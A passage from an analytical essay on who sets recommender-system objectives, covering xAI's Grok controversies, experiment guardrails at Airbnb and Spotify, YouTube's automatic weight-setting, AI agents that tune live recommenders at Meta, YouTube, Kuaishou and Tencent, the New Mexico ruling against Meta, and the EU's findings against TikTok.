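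The companies announced these limits without saying who had ordered them. The second limit was tied to local law, so each country's legislature could decide how far it reached. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make such images in the app afterwards. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff, but none of these measures concerned user active seconds.

The episode became a financial risk for SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, when it acquired xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, in part because of complaints about Grok's images. SpaceX also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By October 14, Ofcom had made no provisional finding. It had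 narrowed its inquiry to illegal content after X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

### The unapproved change of February 2025

A year earlier, in February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. This account is based on Babuschkin's posts, and xAI did not immediately answer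 the reporter's questions.

On that account, one employee proposed and made a change that nobody else approved. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should," because xAI makes its prompts public. Publication did let outsiders catch the change, but xAI's internal controls had let one person alter what Grok told everyone. Requiring a second employee to approve each edit would fix that.

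The same rule would have made no difference to the choice of user active seconds as a metric. Musk was entitled to choose the metric, so even a perfect approval process would have carried out his choice. Outsiders could not have caught it either, because xAI published Grok's prompt but not the metric it used to judge Grok's success. The public learned of the metric from the Washington Post several months after Musk began promoting it.

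### Speed and responsibility

There is a good case for letting one person decide. Goodrow needed six months to persuade YouTube's leaders to adopt watch time, and Facebook took about fourteen months to stop rewarding angry reactions. Musk can make such a change without anyone's agreement. xAI also built quickly under him. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it had brought Grok 3 close to the best models at an unprecedented pace. Outsiders also know whom to hold responsible when a single owner has the final say.

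xAI launched quickly but was slow to correct the problem with the images. More than six months passed between the widely viewed complaint of June 2025 and the first announced restriction, which came only after an international outcry. Moving quickly may not have given xAI much of a lead, either. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* said the company was "iterating really fast" but never made a leap beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had released.

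Musk was clearly in charge, but responsibility below him was muddled. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. An owner who makes the important decisions depends on employees to report problems, and some former employees describe a company where doing so was unwise. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee says Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, and the article quotes the view that people survived by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

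Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit covered by Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a presentation on the subject to its leadership. If so, the company removed a critic just before he could reach the people able to act. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, could object to the flattering ChatGPT update in a launch review, although the company overruled them.

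Fama and Jensen would let one person both manage and control decisions if that person also bears the financial consequences. Musk bore some of them as xAI's owner, which gave him a reason to care about lawsuits and lost markets. But those costs came months after the growth in users, and the people in the images had no stake in the company and no say in its decisions. The record supports letting an owner choose a product's direction quickly, but it gives little support for leaving that owner as the only person who can stop a launch.

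### Who decides after the SpaceX acquisition

The acquisition added a layer of management without reducing Musk's authority. *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts* (Lazarus, 2026) describes him as chief executive, chairman, chief technical officer and "singular decision-making authority." Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, now formally helps oversee xAI's operations, but she says Musk sets the vision and everyone else executes it.

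SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but its independent directors have less power over Musk, the chief executive, than those at many other companies. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for the offering, explains that Musk can elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares, and the remaining directors too while he holds most of the combined votes. SpaceX therefore counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and said it would use exemptions from some governance requirements. The share sale weakens the argument from ownership, because outside shareholders now bear part of the cost of a bad metric but cannot outvote Musk, who chooses it.

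The AI business became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that in November the group laid off about 60 people, most of the team working on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, describes a commercial reason to sideline the product. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to rivals, and Musk has warned engineers that they can be fired for wasting processors.

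## Experiment guardrails, automatic weight-setting and AI agents that tune recommenders

At xAI, only Musk could settle a dispute over a metric. Companies that run thousands of A/B tests cannot send every doubtful result to the chief executive, so some have built escalation into their testing software. Others let software choose ranking weights within limits that people set, or let AI agents adjust a live recommender. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own engineers, who have reason to present their systems favorably and often withhold the names of the metrics.

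### Airbnb's rules for flagging an experiment

Airbnb wanted to stop teams from launching changes that improve their own metrics but harm another team's. Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist there, explained its system in an article called Designing Experimentation Guardrails. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarizes the three rules, which depend on an escalation threshold, t:

- The impact rule flags an experiment if a guardrail metric falls by more than t.
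- The power rule requires a standard error below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8t. (The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result.)
- The "stat sig negative" rule flags any statistically significant fall, however small. It suits especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue.

Suppose t is 0.5 percent, so the standard error must be below 0.4 percent. The table shows how three invented experiments would fare.

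| Measured change | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6% | 0.35% | Flagged, because the fall exceeds 0.5% |
| −0.1% | 0.45% | Fails the power rule and needs about 27% more users |
| −0.3% | 0.10% | Passes the impact and power rules, but flagged if the metric is one of the sensitive ones |

The power rule still allows errors. With a standard error of 0.4 percent, a change that has no effect has an 11 percent chance of showing a fall larger than the 0.5 percent threshold. A change that lowers the metric by 1 percent has the same chance of showing a fall smaller than the threshold and passing. Halving the maximum ratio of standard error to threshold, from 0.8 to 0.4, would cut both risks below 1 percent, but it would require four times as many users and slow every team down.

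When an experiment fails a rule, Airbnb brings in the affected teams and other stakeholders. InfoQ reports that the system flags about 25 experiments a month and that Airbnb eventually stops about five. PostHog, which sells testing software, says in *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* that the other 20 or so launch after discussion. In one of its examples, a team trying to increase bookings stopped showing a property's house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, a guardrail metric, fell.

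In Fama and Jensen's terms, Airbnb takes ratification away from the team that proposed the change, but only when a metric crosses a threshold. This makes good use of knowledge, since the team responsible for a metric usually understands a fall in it better than an executive would. Neither account explains who decides if the teams disagree. The high launch rate shows that a flag starts a discussion and usually doesn't block the launch, but it is little evidence of the quality of the decisions, because either lenient reviewers or an oversensitive threshold would produce it.

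### Spotify's required guardrails

Spotify's platform makes every experiment monitor global guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, and local ones for the feature under test. The company's post *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) first attributes the entire 42 percent to guardrails that detected a regression, but later includes features that merely failed to improve their target metric. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much harm guardrails catch. The post also promotes Confidence, the testing platform that Spotify sells.

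Under the rule in Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, the platform recommends a launch only if at least one goal metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric stays within its limit, no metric deteriorates significantly, and the experiment passes its validity checks. The team can still decide otherwise. Rydberg writes that guardrails "force the conversation" but "don't automate the decision."

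Which changes a guardrail lets through depends on how a company tests the metric as well as which metric it picks. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* distinguishes two tests. An inferiority test passes a change unless there is evidence of harm, while a non-inferiority test passes it only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin. Suppose sales fell by 0.4 percent in an experiment, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +0.4 percent, and the margin is 1 percent. The change passes the inferiority test because the interval includes zero, but it fails the non-inferiority test because a fall of more than 1 percent is still plausible.

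A team can therefore pass an inferiority test by running an experiment too small to detect anything. Spotify's teams often start with this test, and almost all of them adopt the stricter one within a year. In the stricter test, the experimenter picks the margin. Schultzberg considers this useful because it makes people state how much of one metric they would give up for another. But picking the margin also lets the people who want to launch a change decide how much damage it may do, although they cannot opt out of the global guardrails.

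Companies also can't guard every metric, so someone has to choose a fairly short list to protect. PostHog calculates that if two groups of users see identical versions, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level will raise a false alarm about 14 percent of the time with three guardrail metrics and 40 percent with ten. Non-inferiority tests can instead fail to clear a harmless change. If each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of clearing it, the chance that all ten do is only about 11 percent. Spotify compensates by giving each test more statistical power, which requires more users.

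Small losses from many launches can add up without triggering an alarm. More than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen in one year, according to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*. If 50 launches each reduced a metric by 0.2 percent, the metric would fall by 9.5 percent in total, but an alarm set at a 0.5 percent loss per launch would never go off.

A guardrail on core engagement also penalizes any correction that works by getting people to use the product less, as Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments showed.

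### Automated Constraint Targeting at YouTube

When a guardrail blocks a change, the team usually has to retune its weights until the change passes. YouTube automated this job with a system that Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, call Automated Constraint Targeting. People set a minimum for each secondary metric, and the software finds the smallest weights that satisfy all of them:

minimize w1² + w2² + … + wn², subject to Si(W) ≥ εi for every i

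Here Si(W) is the level of secondary metric i when YouTube ranks videos with the weights W, and εi is its minimum. Setting every weight to zero leaves the original ranking unchanged, so the smallest weights change it least.

The software can't test every combination of weights live, so YouTube shows randomly chosen videos in prominent positions for a small share of requests and records how users respond. It arranges these videos in pairs. For any proposed weights, the software works out which video in each pair would rank higher and averages the metric over the higher-ranked videos.

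Suppose the metric is likes. Video A has a score of 0.60 and a 10 percent chance of a like, while video B has a score of 0.50 and a 30 percent chance. If the formula adds w times the chance of a like, B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.5. As w rises, more pairs switch, and the software picks the lowest value at which the average meets the minimum. It repeats this process regularly, for example every day.

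In live experiments, Chang and colleagues changed the model in ways they knew would shift a secondary metric. They then compared a fixed weight chosen by a person with the weight chosen by the software.

| Secondary metric | Change with fixed weight | Change with automatic weight |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the videos | −13.40% | −2.25% |
| Ranking of different formats | +0.39% | +0.03% |

The paper describes both shifts as drops, but its figures show the formats metric rising. In either case, the automatic weight brought that shift close to zero. For the video property, the software removed about 83 percent of the fall. The remaining 2.25 percent is still almost three times the 0.8 percent by which routine retraining typically moves the metric, so the software can fail to meet a set minimum. Its predictions were good but imperfect. For one metric, their correlation with the actual changes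 across 100 past A/B tests was 0.82.

With this system, people approve minimums and software sets the weights, which it can change daily and vary by experiment group. That makes a decision to protect a metric more durable. Under the fixed weight, a change to the model cut the video property by 13 percent although nobody had changed the weight. A team that had argued successfully for that weight could have lost most of its gain without anyone revisiting the decision.

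But if the ranking already satisfies a minimum, the software sets the corresponding weight to zero. If someone had added a weight to promote reliable news, for example, it would have no effect until the news metric fell to its minimum. The software also holds a metric steady whether or not the metric still represents what people want, so it does not protect against proxy drift. Chang and colleagues do not say who at YouTube sets the minimums.

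### CORAL and the agents that propose changes

AI agents built on language models can also decide which changes to try. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe one that Meta has tested on two large social platforms. The operator chooses the objective, J, and a budget, B. In each cycle t, the agent looks for the settings s that solve

maximize Jt(s), subject to ct(s) ≤ B

where c is the operating cost. The best settings keep moving as users, content and other models change, so the agent makes a new decision every three days. It reads statistics on each component, reviews the measured results of its last three cycles and proposes adjustments. If they would exceed the budget, a conventional optimizer finds the closest settings that fit. The software then applies the result to the live recommender, and a person monitors what it does.

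On a video service, the agent divided a fixed budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. Its first proposal slightly increased watch time, but its second overcorrected and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, it reached an allocation that raised watch time by 0.15 percent and viewing sessions by 0.16 percent at no extra serving cost. Separate allocations for different groups raised sessions by 0.23 percent among new users with little viewing history, whom a single allocation tends to serve badly. On another service, the agent chose how much computing to allocate to each group of users. It saved millions of dollars a year, then increased the savings by 44 percent in a second round, with no significant change in engagement.

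The agent on the video service changed settings that determined which videos the ranking models could consider. These settings were not ranking weights, so a review that covered only weights would miss them.

CORAL corrects settings that have become outdated for a given objective, but it does not test whether the objective is still right. If watch time has drifted from what users value, an agent that retunes the system every three days will optimize it for the wrong target faster than engineers who need weeks for each adjustment. Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace human supervision with automated checks on feasibility, the size of changes and safety. Such checks can block an extreme setting, but they can't detect that engagement was a poor objective unless someone has already added another measure of success.

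*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that also propose changes to the objective. They rewrite the reward function, the formula that determines which outcomes a ranking model is trained to favor. One agent added a signal for whether a user is actively engaging with the site. In live tests, this raised the main metric for one part of YouTube by 0.17 percent and a sitewide metric by 0.05 percent. An agent also found better values for four of the formula's parameters in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months.

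People supply the initial research idea and review the results. They also use the agents' instructions to list the important metrics and guardrails, such as a 1 percent limit on the rise in a particular metric. Whoever edits those instructions can redirect the search for a new objective without writing any of its formula.

The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. AgentX, a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, works at a similar pace. *AgentX* (2026) reports that in three weeks, three of the system's agents turned 374 ideas into ten changes fit to launch and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561 percent. Kuaishou also keeps guardrails and human review. But reviewers who receive ten times as many proposals have less time for each, and will probably rely more on the headline metrics that the agents are trying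 to raise.

### RecSys Factory and the weight that had little effect

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses agents more cautiously. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system for three of its businesses. One runs the page that customers see after paying for a telecom product. The page shows up to four of 46 candidate items, and each item's position depends partly on its weight. A business team of non-engineers adjusts these weights every day and made about 920 changes in 30 days.

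A team member can ask the agent in a chat what would happen if an item's weight rose from 0.45 to 0.80. The agent recalculates the day's rankings from about 12 million samples and reports how revenue and the items shown would change. It can also search for weights that raise revenue without reducing another measure. A person then decides whether to change the weights.

The agent also checks whether the weight in the configuration table is the one that affects the page. It divides an item's ranking score by its predicted click rate to recover the effective weight. For one item, the configured weight was 67 times the effective weight. A separate system for quotas and rate limits, which Tencent's agent platform did not control, caused the difference.

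Suppose such an item has a predicted click rate of 10 percent and competes with an item that scores 0.06. Raising its weight from 0.45 to 0.80 should lift its score from 0.045 to 0.080 and put it ahead. If the effective weight is 67 times lower, the score rises only from about 0.0007 to 0.0012, so the item stays behind and customers see no difference. The configuration table would still show the new weight, and the change log would show who approved it.

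The right to edit a weight gives little power if another system can override the edit, so anyone who changes an objective has to check what the system serves afterwards. Facebook's integrity team had a similar problem when it demoted the highest-scoring posts.

A hidden gap can also mislead people about what causes harm. If a safety team lowers a weight and sees no reduction in harm, it may conclude that the weight was never the problem, when the weight was already close to zero in practice. The gap also weakens the power to halt, because restoring last week's configuration will not restore last week's ranking if the overriding system has since changed.

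The 67-fold gap concerns one item on one page. Ao and colleagues do not report how common large gaps are, but they found seven items whose configured weights gave them almost no exposure. They had not designed the agent to look for such gaps, which suggests that ordinary monitoring had missed the 67-fold one. The agent reported the problem, and the company opened a ticket for engineers to investigate.

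Ao and colleagues disagree with Meta's researchers about the long-term role of human supervision, and would keep human approval in any version of their system they release. Their agent sometimes suggested sensible-looking fixes that broke business rules it had no access to, and staff sometimes based decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had recorded. They also want a record of who approved each change in case it causes an incident.

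These are good reasons to keep a person involved when important knowledge exists only in people's heads, as it often does in decisions about an objective. They are weaker reasons to involve a person in dividing computing capacity within a fixed budget. But neither paper shows how well human approval works. Tencent had tried its formal approval procedure for failed training jobs in only 16 test runs, too few to tell whether reviewers catch mistakes or approve without checking.

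### Who sets the thresholds

Airbnb could see the harm from hiding house rules because it already tracked review ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update because they measured whether users liked the answers. A guardrail can detect harm only to what someone has chosen to measure, and the chosen threshold determines how much harm is acceptable.

Meta researchers have proposed that a central board make these choices. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, study launches that should leave metrics unchanged, such as moving code to new infrastructure. Companies often approve these if the confidence interval includes zero, a rule that favors noisy experiments. The researchers instead calculate an expected loss, which is the probability that a change does harm multiplied by the average harm if it does. For a measured effect m with standard error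 s,

expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. When the measured effect is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. A precise experiment with a standard error of 0.5 percent has an expected loss of 0.2 percent, and a noisy one with a standard error of 3 percent has an expected loss of 1.2 percent. The usual rule would approve both. The researchers would launch a change below 0.3 percent, send it for review between 0.3 and 1 percent, and block it above 1 percent, so they would stop the noisy one until the team had collected more data.

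They chose the blocking threshold to match an expert committee's decisions on 17 experiments, 14 of them launched and three blocked. When they predicted each decision from the other 16 experiments, their method matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. Three blocked experiments are very few to learn from, and a good match would show only that the formula can reproduce the committee's decisions. If the committee had accepted too much harm, the threshold would be too lenient for every later launch as well.

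A board would at least have to state how much loss the company will accept in exchange for faster engineering. Alcain and colleagues suggest two ways to handle a launch that affects several metrics. The board could judge it by the worst result, or set conversion weights between the metrics and add up the losses.

Conversion weights would give the board more than the power to halt. Suppose the board decided that losing 1 percent of user satisfaction was as bad as losing 5 percent of watch time, and the company applied this rate to changes to ranking as well as infrastructure. Teams would then launch whatever scored well at that rate, so the board would have much of the power to redefine the objective. The proposal does not specify who should sit on the board.

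## Courts and regulators asked to change a recommender's objective

Courts and regulators can order a company to change its recommender whether or not its executives agree. In 2026 a New Mexico judge found that Meta's pursuit of engagement was harming teenagers, but declined to order changes to the design of its algorithms. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for the largest platforms, has told TikTok in preliminary findings that it needs to adapt its recommender. The New Mexico findings followed a trial in which Meta could challenge the witnesses. The Commission has published little of its evidence, so accounts of the TikTok case rely on press releases, officials' briefings and TikTok's own risk report.

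### What the New Mexico court found

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second phase without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. Earlier nuisance cases in the state concerned matters like a smoky junkyard and contaminated groundwater.

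The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled against Meta on August 6 in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Biedscheid concluded that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms is to optimize engagement, even where this harms teenagers and burdens schools, hospitals and the police, and that this makes the platforms a public nuisance. Meta's experts had testified that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their analysis too restrictive, though he accepted that other companies and other causes also contribute.

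Arvind Narayanan, who had analyzed Twitter's published code, testified for the state that developers set the goals a recommender pursues and that Meta's recommenders maximize engagement for teenagers as well as adults. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms." Recommendations of people also caused harm. In a 2019 document, Meta staff reported that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who approach children to exploit them.

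Narayanan also said Meta could optimize for educational goals, give safety and well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over longer periods than its usual short experiments. Biedscheid agreed that maximizing engagement was not the only way to design such algorithms. He also found that the objective was a choice and that it did harm.

### What the state had asked for

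The state wanted much more than it got, as the judgment's account of its requests shows.

| Subject | The state's proposal | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Changes that the judge called vague | No change to their design |
| Oversight | An independent Child Safety Monitor | Reports from Meta twice a year |
| Age checks | Mandatory tools, with options such as requiring identification or a judge's ruling on a child's age | Mostly Meta's own plan to improve its age predictions and request proof from users who seem to be under 13 |
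| End-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company | A ban | Instagram must remain without it; Facebook and WhatsApp may keep it |
| Money for treatment and prevention | A 15-year program | $567 million, to be spent within five years |

Biedscheid did not quote the requests about algorithms, but in his reading, the state had asked for an outside monitor with the power to redefine the objective. He compared Meta to a polluting factory. An ordinary monitor would measure the pollution and report whether it was within the limits. The state's monitor, he wrote, would also choose which pollutants to test, decide how much of each was acceptable, and determine whether to make the factory "produce a new product that is more to the monitor's liking."

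### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Meta had proposed the factory comparison to argue for limits on the court's power. It said a court may order a factory to stop polluting and repair the damage, but may not demolish the factory or obstruct its production. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it against both sides. In Biedscheid's version, Meta's platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its products, and the harm to children was the pollution. Granting the state's requests about algorithms would be like putting the factory in receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a business in its owner's place.

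His more practical objection was that the requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." If a court orders a company to give well-being more weight, the parties can argue indefinitely over how much weight to give it and how to measure it. The state could have proposed something more exact, such as requiring that predicted survey answers supply a minimum share of each post's score, or that the proportion of teenagers reporting unwanted contact fall by a set amount. The judge did impose a numerical target elsewhere, requiring Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. Meta will report that rate itself, and nobody can directly count the images it misses.

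A precise numerical target in the court order would also have been a proxy, and it could have drifted from what it was meant to measure. Meta can edit a ranking weight in a day, but changing the order could require new evidence and a hearing.

Biedscheid thought an order to change the algorithms would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, because it would directly alter how the platforms display content. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to control speech, and Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. He had already held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim itself, because the claim concerned Meta's design choices and not its users' posts. He treated autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) much like the algorithms, but notifications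 and like counts seemed to him less closely tied to content.

These two rulings are hard to reconcile. The judge treated the recommender's design as separate enough from users' posts to make Meta liable, but too close to them for a court to change. He also relied on *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision that undercuts his view of Section 230. That court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect them. If Meta's ranking is likewise its own expression, Section 230 is a weaker obstacle to changing it, but the First Amendment is a stronger one. An appeals court could therefore reject the judge's view of Section 230 and still refuse to order changes to the algorithms.

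Biedscheid also worried about harming one competitor, since the state had sued only Meta. According to a 2024 Pew survey in the trial record, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. If a court made Instagram less absorbing, some teenagers would probably leave for apps that still maximize engagement, and they might be no better off. The judge concluded that industry-wide features such as autoplay were a matter for legislatures and executive agencies.

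This is a good argument for legislation, but it also applies to the limits he did impose, because those limits do not bind Meta's rivals. He considered the limits less damaging to Meta but did not estimate the cost of either approach.

### The limits the judge ordered instead

For New Mexico users under 18, Meta must:

- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram combined;
- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year, except for messages from people the user is connected to and urgent alerts;
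- hide like counts unless a parent or guardian allows them.

The cap of 90 hours a month allows about three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the heaviest 1 percent of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The cap would cut their use by more than a third. A teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the apps would not be affected. The cap also counts an hour of messaging a friend the same as an hour of watching videos about dieting.

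The cap changes Meta's incentives for the heaviest users, because once a teenager is certain to reach 90 hours, a more absorbing feed cannot add any time. For everyone below the cap, Meta still gains from each additional minute, and the feed still ranks posts by the objective the judge found harmful.

The limit on notifications should also lower a metric that Meta cares about, since a diagram in a 2020 internal presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Meta had proposed measures on notifications, and Biedscheid wrote that he was largely adopting its proposals on problematic use. His order makes it harder for Meta to abandon those measures when they hurt its metrics.

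One order restricts the recommender directly by barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to that minor, even if its models predict that the two are likely to interact. This works like a guardrail that allows zero such recommendations, and it leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. The order addresses recommended connections between adults and teenagers, which Biedscheid called the most significant source of exploitation.

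The state also received a limited power to block changes. For five years, Meta may not weaken its minimum protections against child exploitation without the state's written agreement or a court order. State officials can edit and approve the safety messages Meta must display, including one for new teenage users about "rabbit holes" and how to reset their recommendations, but they have no say over the ranking that creates the rabbit holes.

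### Why there is no monitor

Besides objecting to the monitor's proposed powers, Biedscheid doubted that one person could be useful across an order that ranged from age prediction to police reports. He preferred requirements clear enough that the state could check compliance and return to court if Meta broke them. He left open appointing a monitor later if the same requirement kept causing disputes.

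The judge's objection to a monitor who could redesign the product is persuasive. But a monitor limited to measurement would have avoided that objection and given the court evidence independent of Meta. Instead, Meta will report on its own compliance every June and December. The judge provided better for outside researchers. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who is qualified to study the company's data, so independent evidence about the effects of its ranking could still emerge.

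### The money and the appeal

Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan compares the ruling to cleaning up a "superfund site," badly contaminated land that the US government has marked for cleanup. The New Mexico Department of Justice, in *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), describes the case as the first to hold a social media company "financially and structurally accountable" for products that endanger children. The structural changes are modest because they leave the feed's objective the same.

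With the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million. It earned about $60 billion in 2025, according to an Associated Press explainer, KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total is less than six days' profit. Investors seemed to shrug it off. (A later New Mexico ruling that ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, covered in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, concerned its statements about data privacy.)

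Meta said it would appeal, according to *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* (Becker's Behavioral Health), and no ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December. If the company posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. Such bonds usually also suspend enforcement, so New Mexico's teenagers may wait years for the limits to take effect.

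### What the Digital Services Act requires of a recommender

The European Union has legislation of the kind Biedscheid thought necessary. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being. They must do so at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how the design of the recommender contributes to the risks. Article 35 requires these platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, and it lists adapting the recommender as one option.

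A company may have to change its objective to comply with the Act if the objective creates a serious risk and nothing else reduces that risk effectively, though the Act doesn't prescribe what to optimize. The duty to assess risks before a launch is a weaker check on gradual changes because a company could argue that no single adjustment to a ranking weight is a new function with a critical impact.

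### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On February 6, 2026, it announced its preliminary view that the app's addictive design broke the law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system." It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It thought TikTok needed to change the "basic design of its service," for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender.

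The press release did not explain how TikTok should adapt the recommender. A court order with the same instruction would have been open to the objection that Biedscheid made to New Mexico's requests. A preliminary finding can be less specific because it sets out what the company has to answer and leaves the company to propose a remedy. A TikTok spokesperson called the finding "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

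The Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on TikTok's "For You" feed on November 6. The November case concerned the recommender's objective much more directly. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, to their knowledge, the first such enforcement action anywhere. They wanted TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on implicit signals such as viewing time.

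Commission investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, on themes such as sadness and dieting, because the alleged harm came from repetition. They found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. A regulator can therefore test what a feed does to users without obtaining its weights. However, outsiders cannot yet check the results, because the Commission is keeping its methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

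TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

Explicit preferences are also an imperfect proxy. Most people rarely state any, and a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting. But unlike viewing time, they let a user who cannot stop watching something ask for less of it. This works only if the recommender gives the request enough weight, and the Commission says that TikTok's does not.

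### How TikTok assessed the risk

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk report that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" could harm people even when every video followed the rules. But TikTok rated that risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison, and it concluded that its safeguards reduced the category's risk from medium-high to medium.

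To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so removals are a poor proxy for how well it works. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone fifty permitted ones about loneliness in a row. The report also does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information," so the public cannot see the threshold the company sets.

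TikTok's experiments also raise the question of who may withhold a safeguard. In August, US senators asked the company about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and cited by Martin, TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10 percent of users, who did not receive changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not establish that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, and Article 35 requires effective safeguards. But a control group that large leaves many people unprotected, and its size and duration deserve as much scrutiny as a launch.

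### What could follow in Europe

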